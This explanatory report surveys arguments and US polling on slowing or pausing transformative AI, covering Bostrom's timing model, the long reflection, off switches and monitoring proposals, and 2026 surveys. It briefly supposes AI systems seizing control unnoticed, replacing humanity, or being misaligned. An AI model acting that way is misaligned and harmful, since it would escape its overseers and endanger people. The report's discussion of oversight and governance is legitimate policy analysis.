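# Public and elite attitudes toward delaying transformative AI and keeping options open

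## What does it mean to delay AI or to keep options open?

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies are trying to build systems that could do most intellectual work better than people can. Some governments want those systems as soon as possible. Other people, including many of the engineers working on them, want companies to slow down, pause, or never build them. Still others aren't asking for a delay now but want to be able to impose one later if things go badly. The argument reached a wide audience in 2023 and became much more intense in 2026, as AI systems began to do a large share of the work of developing new AI.

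### The basic terms

*Transformative AI* is AI that would change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. *Radical Optionality*, by the legal researchers Winter and Bullock (2026), uses almost the same definition but adds the agricultural revolution to the comparison. Because the definition is based on effects, many middling systems could meet it if together they took over enough of the economy's work.

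*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, but people with influence over AI use the word differently. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on technological risk, uses it for AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a September 2026 bill from US Congress members Sanders and Casar, sets a lower bar. It covers any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, as well as any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Matching humans is much easier than far exceeding them, and a court could plausibly find that some models already on sale come close. President Donald Trump announced that US government documents would replace "artificial" intelligence with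 "super" intelligence, according to Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*, so in those documents the word may now cover any AI system, even a simple one such as a spam filter.

*Frontier AI* means the most capable models at a given time, so a rule for frontier AI covers different systems each year.

*Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems doing the research that produces the next, more capable AI systems. People disagree about how much of that work AI must do before the term applies. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reserves it for an AI that designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic had not reached that point. In May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged, but people still chose most of the goals. By September, Anthropic's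 chief executive was using the term more loosely, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) described recursive self-improvement as already starting across the industry. It matters for delay because each improvement would bring the next one sooner, leaving less time to make decisions in between.

### From racing to prohibition

Proposals for how fast to go run roughly from the quickest to the most restrictive:

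1. Race ahead. Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States would encourage the technology, "not rein it in", and rejected international control of it.
2. Build with safeguards. Under laws in California and New York, as Winter and Bullock describe them, frontier developers may carry on but must publish their policies for dealing with catastrophic risks.
3. Pace. Amodei wants AI companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, so that safety work can keep up while training continues.
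4. Pause for a fixed time. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute circulated a letter asking for a six-month halt on AI training, which Silicon Valley did not heed, as Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) noted.
5. Prohibit until conditions are met. Signatories of the institute's later statement want no superintelligence before there is broad scientific consensus that developers will build it safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in.
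6. Never build. The Sanders–Casar bill would ban superintelligence permanently, though it faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

The proposals on this list don't fall neatly along one line, because they apply to different kinds of AI. Sanders and Casar's bill would ban superintelligence permanently but pause other advanced AI only until a new federal agency has rules and a review process in place. The Future of Life Institute's signatories leave ordinary AI tools alone. In the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, denied that their demand was a ban or a moratorium in the usual sense. A yes to "should AI be stopped?" is therefore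 hard to interpret without knowing which AI the person had in mind.

The proposals also end in different ways. A six-month pause ends on a set date, whatever has been learned by then. A conditional prohibition ends when someone judges that its conditions have been met, but the statement doesn't specify who would judge this or how to measure "strong public buy-in", so the prohibition could last as long as a permanent ban.

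Pacing is the hardest position to define. For Amodei it does not mean halting training, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable. Yet one of that essay's five principles for legislation is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, which amounts to prohibiting that one activity. The word has also spread beyond the companies. Borenstein (2026), in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing of AI" on the day of Trump's speech.

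### Delaying now and being able to delay later

Delaying AI now means making developers train more powerful models later than they otherwise would. Building the ability to delay means preparing ways to slow training in the future without restricting it today. This ability consists mostly of monitoring, verification, an off switch and legal powers.

Monitoring means that somebody outside a company knows what the company is training. Amodei's version places independent evaluators inside each developer with access like an employee's, much as supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Verification is more demanding because a developer has to be able to prove to its rivals, including foreign ones, that it has stopped. Anthropic considers this much harder for AI than for other technologies. A training run is easier to hide than a missile silo, its inputs have ordinary uses, and a developer that secretly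 continues could take the lead.

An off switch is the means of enforcing a halt. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants work toward superintelligence stopped, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that it would give governments the technical, institutional and legal capability to restrict the most powerful general systems if the political will appeared (testimony on openparliament.ca). It would not shut down all AI. Part of the switch could be built into hardware. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that need valid authorization to run, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Commercial "kill switches" serve a different purpose. The software company MuleSoft offers one that can halt a single AI agent or a customer's entire account,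 but it would not slow the training of the next model.

Legal powers matter because competitors who agree to slow down may violate antitrust law, which is why Amodei expects some kinds of coordination to need government support. Somebody must also decide in advance what triggers a slowdown, what ends it and who adjudicates.

A person can want all of this without wanting a delay. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked for US support in developing such tools. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were not asking for a change of pace now. Dean Ball of OpenAI signed without claiming to know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, signed believing that survival requires a coordinated slowdown. People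 with either attitude could therefore sign the same letter, and headlines blur the difference further. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported a request for tools to use "if it ever becomes necessary", under a headline about an "AI slowdown plan".

A single lab could also stop tomorrow without any new machinery, although Anthropic thinks a lone pause would mostly change who is in front. Some people object to the machinery itself, and thezvi complains that they cry "international tyranny" at any groundwork for a deal. Their fear has some logic, since a government with an off switch might use it for its own ends. By contrast, Nate Soares, a colleague of Bourgon's, thinks talk of options is far too mild for a technology that could wipe humanity out.

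How far the wish to keep options open can stay separate from the wish to delay AI depends on timing. Winter and Bullock want governments to build capacity while avoiding heavy regulation, and they expect building that capacity to take years. If transformative AI arrives sooner, the ability to slow it will come too late unless something else slows it first.

### Option value, reversibility and lock-in

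Option value is the worth of being able to choose later, when you know more. Suppose a train ticket costs $100 without a refund and $115 with a full one, and you have a one-in-four chance of having to cancel. The refundable ticket then costs you $86.25 on average (three-quarters of $115), so the right to change your mind is worth more than the extra $15. But this holds only if you find out that you have to cancel in time to return the ticket.

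Amodei objected to the 2023 pause letter on the grounds that the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones, so a pause would have provided more time but little to study. Amodei now regards current models as a rich source of evidence and thinks that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk.

Reversibility is how fully and how easily people can undo the results of a decision. A bad haircut grows out in a few weeks, while removing a tattoo takes money and many sessions and may leave a scar. Reversibility matters as much for decisions to delay AI as for decisions to rush it. Winter and Bullock warn that regulatory regimes are harder to change than people expect, so a government that slows AI by law may struggle to reverse course.

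Lock-in is a state of affairs that is very hard to change once established, and it can happen without anyone intending it. The QWERTY keyboard is a mild example. Typewriter makers settled on it in the nineteenth century, and phones still use it because everyone has learned it and every manufacturer supplies it. The worry about AI is that a system, or a small group controlling one, might fix who holds power or which values prevail for as long as civilization lasts.

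### The long reflection

The most ambitious proposal for keeping options open is the "long reflection," which William MacAskill, a moral philosopher at Oxford, described in a January 2018 interview with the careers-advice group 80,000 Hours. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects this and other early sources. Aristotle was brilliant and morally serious and still defended slavery, so MacAskill argued that people today are probably making mistakes of a similar size without noticing. He concluded that civilization should hold off from irreversible steps, such as spreading to the stars with one set of values, until it has a better idea of what is worth wanting.

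In MacAskill's version of the long reflection, humanity would first reduce the risk of extinction to almost zero. Then, for ten thousand years or more, it would commit itself to as little as possible while it debated what matters and improved things that nearly every moral view would welcome, such as empathy, cooperation and knowledge of the world. MacAskill compares this to a person thinking before choosing a career, with ten thousand years in a future of billions equivalent to a few minutes' thought. Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, made the long reflection the second of three phases in *The Precipice* (2020), which *What is existential security* quotes. It follows "existential security", where the risk of catastrophe is low and stays low, and precedes the fulfilment of humanity's potential. Proposed lengths range from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to MacAskill's "perhaps" a million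 years, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Long reflection*.

MacAskill imagines the reflection happening in a world with far more technology than today's, where AI systems supply arguments and people keep the final judgment about right and wrong. It requires that nobody lock anything in before then, but none of this is a plan for pausing AI.

One objection in the *Long reflection* entry is that the stages may be impossible to separate, because reaching safety could itself require large irreversible decisions, for example about global government. Lukas Gloor, a researcher whom MichaelA quotes at length, doubts the argument from option value for a different reason. He argues that if careful and well-meaning people end up in charge of the future, they will already have avoided most of the bad outcomes. He worries more about futures that pass a point of no return by accident,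 in which such people never get to choose.

### Whose attitudes, and how much they cost

In surveys, the public means adults in general, most of whom do not work on AI and some of whom have never thought about delaying it. Elites are people with unusual knowledge of AI or unusual influence over it: researchers, company leaders and their staff, government officials, and signatories of public statements. These elite groups overlap; Amodei, for example, both runs a company and signs statements. Large petitions include both elites and the public. The Future of Life Institute has counted at least 71,390 signatures on its superintelligence statement, including those of Prince Harry, Trump's former aide Steve Bannon, and tens of thousands of people with no public role. Because people chose whether to sign, the count can't be used to estimate what share of the population agrees.

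A company that holds back a model gives up revenue and perhaps its lead, while someone who tells a pollster that AI should slow down gives up nothing. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sen. Bernie Sanders' office in September 2026, quoted promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their technology outran their safeguards, and said that none of them had taken meaningful steps to back up those promises. This claim came from a sponsor of the bill and was probably too sweeping. According to thezvi, in July OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already described a partial halt at the company to deal with misaligned models.

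Choices that require sacrifice are also an imperfect guide to attitudes toward delay. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, but nobody can test this until there is a way to verify what those developers are doing. In the meantime, a company that keeps racing may sincerely want everyone to slow down or may never have meant to stop, and its conduct would look the same either way.

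## What are the best arguments for waiting and for going ahead?

Many people who disagree about delaying AI agree that AI could be both very dangerous and very useful. They differ on how likely a disaster is, whether extra time would help anyone prevent it, and how much people would lose by waiting. A simple model helps show which of these questions a given argument is about.

### A model of waiting

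Suppose a developer could launch a powerful AI system today or wait a year. Call the chance that launching is catastrophic p and the size of the loss L, so that launching today has an expected loss of p·L. If the developer waits and the system is dangerous, there is a chance s that researchers find out in time and the developer cancels the launch. Waiting costs c either way, mostly because everyone gets the benefits of a safe system a year late. The expected loss from waiting is therefore p·(1 − s)·L + c, and waiting beats launching now by

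p·s·L − c

With a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe, an even chance of discovering the danger in time and a loss of 1,000 units, that comes to 50 − c. A delay is then worth having if it costs less than 50 units. This assumes no false alarms, meaning that nobody ever cancels a safe system by mistake. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different answers:

| Change to the example | Gain from waiting | The dispute behind it |
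|---|---|---|
| None | 50 − c | How likely and how bad a catastrophe is |
| A bad launch can be undone for 20 units | 1 − c | Whether mistakes with AI are reversible |
| A rival launches anyway with probability 0.6, at the same risk | 20 − c | Whether others would stop too |
| Waiting teaches nothing (s = 0) | −c | What anyone would do with the extra time |

The case for waiting depends heavily on whether a failure could be reversed, so two people who give a pollster the same probability of AI failure may have different reasons to wait. Someone who expects AI to fail slowly and visibly, so that engineers can patch or withdraw it, has little reason to wait even if failure is quite likely. The reason is much stronger, even if failure is unlikely, for a person who expects it to take the form of a system seizing control before anybody notices.

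The rival reduces the gain from waiting, which helps only in the 40% of cases where nobody else launches. Economists who study investment under uncertainty usually find that firms should put off irreversible steps until they know more. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows how a race can remove this reason to wait. If a catastrophe would hurt every competitor equally, whoever caused it, a company would suffer the same harm whether it went first or second. That harm therefore doesn't affect its decision about timing, but the prize for winning does. Executives can sincerely fear a catastrophe and still have a selfish reason to race. An agreement that cut the chance of a rival launching from 0.6 to 0.2 would double the value of waiting, from 20 units to 40, which is why people who want a delay put so much effort into agreements between companies and between states.

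The last row covers Amodei's old question about what people would do with the extra time. A pause has a higher s if safety researchers keep working than if everyone stops.

The table leaves out losses from false alarms. If a safe system is worth 100 units and there is a one-in-ten chance that misleading evidence makes people abandon it, waiting loses another 9 units (0.9 × 0.1 × 100). Critics of nuclear regulation think something like this happened to nuclear power. Winter and Bullock write that hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution that cheaper nuclear plants could have prevented.

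### Bostrom's case for speed

The most detailed argument that c is large comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* first made many readers worry about AI. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die in surgery but will certainly die without it. He objects to comparing the development of superintelligence with Russian roulette, because a person who refuses to play is safe, whereas about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

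For the sake of analysis, Bostrom adopts a person-affecting view, in which what matters is how life goes for people who exist or will exist anyway. In practice he counts only people alive today. He told readers that he would not endorse this view all things considered.

His simplest calculation compares launching at once with never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured aging and kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, so x must be below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the cure for aging. If superintelligence added only 20 years to life expectancy, the threshold would be 33%.

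Of course, nobody has to choose between now and never. Bostrom next assumes that safety research shrinks the risk by a fixed percentage each year, while people go on dying of ordinary causes. These are some of the delays that maximize life expectancy:

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
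| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Launching early is usually better when safety work progresses very slowly, because waiting achieves little. If progress is very fast, the work is soon done and the wait is short. The longest waits make sense when progress is moderate or the initial risk is extreme.

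Under the formula behind the table, the best time to launch is when the risk that the system kills everyone has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). The yearly death rate is m₀ before superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5%) and m₁ afterwards (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which the risk shrinks. If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and the launch point is a risk of about 19%. Waiting another year would then lower the risk by just under two percentage points, but 2.5% of people would die during that year.

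But 2.5% is too high for the near future. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.8% of eight billion. Bostrom's constant death rate gives the right average lifespan but overstates deaths in the early years, when most of those alive are still fairly young. Using 0.8% in the same rule lowers the launch point from about 19% to about 6%. Starting from a 20% risk, the wait is then roughly a decade instead of eight months.

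Discounting the future also favors waiting in this model. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a year of life a century from now counts about a twentieth as much as a year today, so most of the value of the 1,400 years disappears. The threshold in the launch-or-never calculation drops from 97% to about 44%. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay grows from eight months to 2.6 years. With an initial risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, it grows from zero to 29 years. But if life after superintelligence is twice as good as life now, both delays fall to zero.

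Bostrom advises developers to reach the capability for superintelligence quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. In one scenario, developers need five years to build a deployable system, and the risk falls by 5% a year in the meantime. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the following year, then much more slowly. The best pause is about nine months if the initial risk is 20%, and 1.3 years if it is 50%. These lengths come largely from the assumptions, since 1.3 years is exactly when the fast progress ends. If developers could skip the first five years, they should do so at either level of risk and then pause for 1.3 years.

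Safety tests change the advice again, because the developer can choose when to launch based on the results instead of fixing a date in advance. In the same scenario, with the initial risk unknown, adding tests lengthened the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and reduced the risk at launch from about 20% to 17%. In another scenario, tests shortened the average pause by two years because good results allowed earlier launches.

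A late pause isn't always better than an early one. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a mathematical study of pacing, finds that a short pause is worth more when more danger lies ahead and when the findings from it stay useful for longer. If developers put more effort into safety during a pause than they otherwise would, delaying the pause also delays that effort.

Bostrom lists many ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. People might pause too early, decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. An exemption for national security could shift the work to the military. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so that AI jumped ahead suddenly when it ended. A temporary halt could also be repeatedly extended until it became permanent. He finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use some of its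 lead to take precautions, because such a pause ends by itself when a rival catches up, but he notes that current leads are only a few months. Government moratoriums and international bans can last longer, with more risk of lasting too long.

One reader replied that most items on this list describe a pause that has failed, for example because it didn't cover chips and algorithms. An ideal pause would avoid those failures, but a government choosing a policy has to consider how likely they are. Bostrom says that his analysis alone doesn't support any particular policy.

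Medical progress without superintelligence would weaken the case for hurrying. Bostrom gives the example of people becoming confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years would then lead to fewer deaths than waiting ten years does now. He never estimates how likely such progress is, although it could change his conclusion more than most of the quantities he models.

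### Future generations and consent

The optimal launch date can move back by years if people alive today are willing to make a modest sacrifice for future generations. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader rebuilt the timing model and assumed that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for all future generations. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the optimal launch moved from eight months away to 11 years away, and life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008. Under this assumption, an immediate launch was no longer optimal in any of the cases in the table above.

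Bostrom himself made a similar case in a 2003 paper, showing that very long delays can be worthwhile in theory if they reduce the risk of extinction, because so many people could live in the future. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similar result. Its hypothetical planner, who cares about everyone's welfare, would give up a substantial share of consumption to remove an extinction risk, even one that could never exceed 0.000001. The planner would give up more at a lower discount rate, whereas in Bostrom's analysis of people alive today, a lower rate favors hurrying because they put more weight on the long lives they could gain.

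The reader who rebuilt Bostrom's timing model also used a comparison to show what the person-affecting calculation leaves out. One hypothetical launch has a 97% chance of killing everyone and a 3% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years of life. Another is certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years. Both yield the same expected years of life, yet the second sounds monstrous, and the first is arguably worse because it will probably leave nobody to have descendants. Bostrom answered that the simple calculation shows only when life expectancy rises, not whether such a risk is acceptable. He added that there may be a moral difference between deliberately killing people and allowing technology to progress.

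Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, also objected in the same discussion that people alive today want more than years of healthy life for themselves. They want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom had considered the wish for one's children to be happy and thought it roughly cancelled out, since some people would wait for their grandchildren's sake and others would hurry for their parents' sake. That reasoning doesn't address the wish for humanity to continue.

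It remains unclear how strong that wish is. In the discussion on LessWrong, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, pointed out that governments plan to contain nuclear waste for hundreds of years. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on people alive now and leave debts to future generations. Another participant cited research by Schubert and colleagues, who found that people did not consider human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way.

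The surgery comparison also raises the question of consent. A heart patient agrees to risk only their own life. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematical statistician, complains that Bostrom never mentions consent and argues that nobody should build superintelligence without the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. He guesses that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. On the general question of consent, Bostrom answers that a patient can make the final decision and still want somebody to work out the odds.

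*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* criticizes the argument from future generations and the longtermist view that the enormous number of people who could live in the future should weigh heavily in decisions now. An asteroid that destroyed all complex life would prevent perhaps 10²³ future lives. If AI systems replaced humanity, it would be a terrible disaster for eight billion people, but the AI systems could go on to build their own civilization. A strict utilitarian counts well-being wherever it occurs, so the loss might be far smaller than the loss from the asteroid. If this argument is right, the usual case for delay relies on an unstated preference for the human species.

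One reply is that AI systems may not be conscious, in which case a civilization of them could contain no well-being. Defenders of the argument answer that nobody knows whether AI systems would be conscious, and that an AI civilization could just as well turn out better than ours. But this uncertainty is a reason to wait, because humans could still create an AI civilization later if they learned it would be wonderful, while no humans would be left to reverse a bad replacement. The objection also matters only to strict utilitarians, since most people readily admit that they want humanity to survive.

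### Keeping options without a delay

Winter and Bullock use "radical optionality" to mean building up governments' capacity to act, without slowing AI now. In the model's terms, they want policies that raise s, the chance of finding out in time, and add almost nothing to c. Bullock (2026) places this approach between letting AI companies regulate themselves and banning new systems until developers prove them safe.

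Several of their policies would make more information about AI risks available. Developers would publish their plans for severe risks and report more sensitive details privately to the government, and independent auditors would check whether developers followed their plans. Employees could warn officials about a serious danger without losing their jobs, even if nobody had broken a law. Governments would share what they learned with one another and pay for more testing of new models, starting in the United States with a larger budget and wider mandate for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

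Other policies would help governments use the information. Winter and Bullock want better pay and faster hiring for technical staff, and a reserve of outside experts to call on in emergencies. They want stronger security at AI companies, because a government can't control a model that a foreign power has stolen. They also want rules that regulators can update, since fixed thresholds can quickly become outdated. A vetoed California bill from 2024 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent under $6 million on the final training run for the model underlying one of the world's best systems. Winter and Bullock also oppose federal laws that would stop US states from regulating AI while Congress has no rules of its own.

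Winter and Bullock argue that their policies would slow innovation only a little because they require little of developers. Under a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed but never finalized, about five companies would each have sent the government one email every few months. Protecting whistleblowers requires almost no new work from an employer. Winter and Bullock admit that audits are more of a burden, but expect them to be manageable if auditors protect trade secrets. Taxpayers would pay most of the cost, and the proposed spending is radical. Governments would spend almost without limit, on the grounds that a measure with a 95% chance of being useless is still worth paying for if it has a 5% chance of helping with the most important invention in history.

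That reasoning works only for measures that can't do much harm, because a 5% chance of badly mishandling the same invention would matter just as much. Winter and Bullock warn against counterproductive policies, but much of the difficulty is telling in advance which policies those are.

A larger problem is that none of the main policies would halt a launch. Even if people knew about a danger, somebody would still have to pass a law or use an existing power to stop it. In their argument about state laws, Winter and Bullock point out that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. They prefer their plan to a moratorium on its merits, but they say people who want something stricter should support it anyway, because a treaty against frontier AI has no realistic chance of becoming law soon.

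### When the wrong people hold the options

Officials with the power to stop AI might ignore a warning or use their authority to punish opponents. Because of these risks, Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers out of their plan. They also suggest that governments should use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. They think most of their measures, such as testing models, would protect citizens much more than threaten them.

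Their answer deals with abuse better than with neglect. Gloor doubts the value of keeping options open because careful people in charge would already have avoided most bad outcomes. To illustrate this with numbers, suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In one, careful leaders always act on a warning, and a catastrophe would cause a loss of only 200 units because they have prepared well. In the other, reckless leaders act on a warning one time in ten, and the loss would be 1,800. The average loss is still 1,000 and leaders act on 55% of warnings, so multiplying the averages suggests that waiting is worth 27.5 units before subtracting its downsides. The correct figure is 9.5, because leaders ignore most warnings in the world where a catastrophe would do more damage.

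This is a good reason to discount option value, though 9.5 is still above zero. It is also a reason to care which options people preserve. Publishing test results gives voters, courts and rival companies a chance to react when leaders don't, while a secret emergency power helps only if the person holding it is wise. Going ahead doesn't avoid the problem, since it leaves the decision with whoever runs the leading companies and governments today.

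Critics of the long reflection worry about power too. Keeping humanity from taking irreversible steps for thousands of years would mean stopping everyone who didn't want to wait, including people who only wanted to settle elsewhere in space. It is hard to imagine who could do that, or why anyone should trust them. Even if humanity did wait, the reflection might end without agreement, or with a malevolent group in control of the result. Critics also argue that planning for such an era takes effort away from preventing the worst outcomes now.

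These objections are strong against a civilization-wide pause lasting millennia, but much weaker against postponing one launch by a year or two, which would not require global agreement about values or a world government that survives for ten thousand years. People can also start thinking about what they value before any long pause begins. But even a short halt needs someone to enforce it, so people would still have to settle who holds that power.

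A broader objection to delay is that the same caution about irreversible change would have ruled out much of the progress people now enjoy. Most people today would say the industrial revolution should not have been delayed to keep options open, but they know how it turned out. People at the time did not, and they had little to gain from waiting, because nobody in 1780 could test a factory economy before living in one. AI developers can test a system before they release it, so a delay could teach them something useful, provided they are willing to act on what they find.

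## How many Americans want AI slowed, and how far can the polls be trusted?

Most Americans say AI is developing too fast. In four national polls from 2026, between 63% and 71% thought so, and no more than 8% thought it was moving too slowly. Pollsters seldom ask people to weigh the arguments for and against delaying AI, and more often ask about its speed.

### The main polls on pace

The newest of the four polls is from AP-NORC (2026), a polling center that the Associated Press runs with NORC at the University of Chicago. Between 24 and 28 September, it surveyed 2,140 adults online and by phone, all from a panel that NORC recruits at random. Of these adults, 64% believed AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly (Labow, 2026).

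On 9–11 May, The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,549 adult citizens, "How do you feel about the pace at which AI is advancing?" The choices were too fast, at the right pace or too slowly. Three weeks later, it asked 1,604 adult citizens, "Do you think AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" and also let them answer "don't know". Pew Research Center had offered a similar option in February, according to its *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026).

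| Poll (2026) | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Don't know or not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% | none reported |
| The Economist/YouGov, 9–11 May | 71% | 27% | 2% | not offered |
| The Economist/YouGov, 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% |
| Pew Research Center, 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |

The margin of error is 2.9 points for AP-NORC's poll and 3.5 points for each of YouGov's. If pollsters repeated a survey many times with new random samples, about 95% of the results would fall within that margin of the true figure. But the margin only accounts for chance differences in who ends up in the sample. A leading question, or a sample that misses certain kinds of people, can cause much larger errors.

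Small changes in wording can also change what a poll measures. When Fox News asked registered voters about the *use* of AI, about six in ten thought it was moving too quickly, three in ten thought the pace was right, and 6% thought it was too slow. A voter could object to a trucking firm replacing its dispatchers with a chatbot and have no view on whether frontier AI should become more powerful. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a slight majority thought AI was developing faster than they had expected, but people can be surprised by the pace without objecting to it.

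*The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 adults that Bryson Gillette conducted for the Future of Life Institute between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI", which is roughly the same as superintelligence. 64% thought either that nobody should develop it until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible.

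The 64% combines people who want superhuman AI never to exist with people who would accept it once it was safe. The full results, in Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), show that 30% held the first view, which leaves about 34% for the second. Respondents were less hostile to "expert-level" AI, which would match skilled professionals but not surpass them. For this kind of AI, 17% chose never and 40% wanted proof of safety first.

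In July 2023, YouGov surveyed 1,001 voters for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favors caution. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that 72% wanted to slow AI development down and 8% wanted to speed it up. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* noted that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw a divergence between elite and popular opinion in these numbers.

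The Sentience Institute's 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey found a lower figure. In it, 49% of respondents thought AI development was too fast, 30% thought the pace was fine, 2.5% thought it was too slow and 19% were uncertain. So the share of people worried about the pace in 2023 was either about half or nearly three-quarters, depending on which survey question is cited.

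### Who worries most, and who worries least

Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call the pace too fast in every 2026 poll that gives figures by party, but the gap varied widely. AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said so, a gap of 22 points. YouGov (2026) reported 77% and 68% in May, a gap of 9 points. By the start of June, YouGov's figures were 71% and 66%, a gap of 5 points, and independents were the least likely to say so, at 59%.

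Chance is unlikely to explain all of this. AP-NORC gives margins of error of 4.3 points for Democrats and 4.7 for Republicans, so the margin on the difference is about 6.4 points (the square root of 4.3² + 4.7²). The true gap in September was probably between 16 and 28 points, well above YouGov's figures from the spring. One possible reason is that AP-NORC counts people who lean toward a party as members of it. Another is that its interviews began two days after Trump's UN speech against reining AI in, and Republicans may have followed his lead.

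The margin of error also weakens the popular claim, based on the AP-NORC poll, that majorities of both parties think AI is moving too fast. With a margin of 4.7 points, the true figure for Republicans could be as low as 49%. YouGov's two polls make a Republican majority more likely, but the AP-NORC poll alone doesn't establish one.

The polls disagree about age. The AP-NORC figures in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) show younger people worrying more, but YouGov found the opposite, as did the Harris poll in Axios' *Americans to business* (2025). The Harris poll asked people to choose between companies developing AI slowly to get it right and developing it quickly with mistakes along the way. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* broke down the Harris answers by generation.

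| Poll and answer | Youngest group | Oldest group |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 2026: too fast | 70% (under 30) | 60% (60 and over) |
| YouGov, May 2026: too fast | 64% (under 30) | 79% (65 and over) |
| Harris, 2025: go slowly | 74% (Gen Z) | 91% (Boomers) |

Young people have become more negative about AI. Gallup found that 47% of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good in 2026, up from 36% a year earlier. But this can't explain why the older group was 19 points less worried in AP-NORC's poll than in YouGov's. The two organizations differ slightly in the age brackets they use and in how they find older people.

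Fox News found both patterns in its own polling. Voters aged 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to think the use of AI was moving too fast. But in December 2025, Fox's pollsters asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between careful development and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that the under-30s were more likely to choose careful development. Perhaps older voters dislike the pace but dislike the thought of losing to China even more. Neither the young nor the old are consistently the most worried across these polls.

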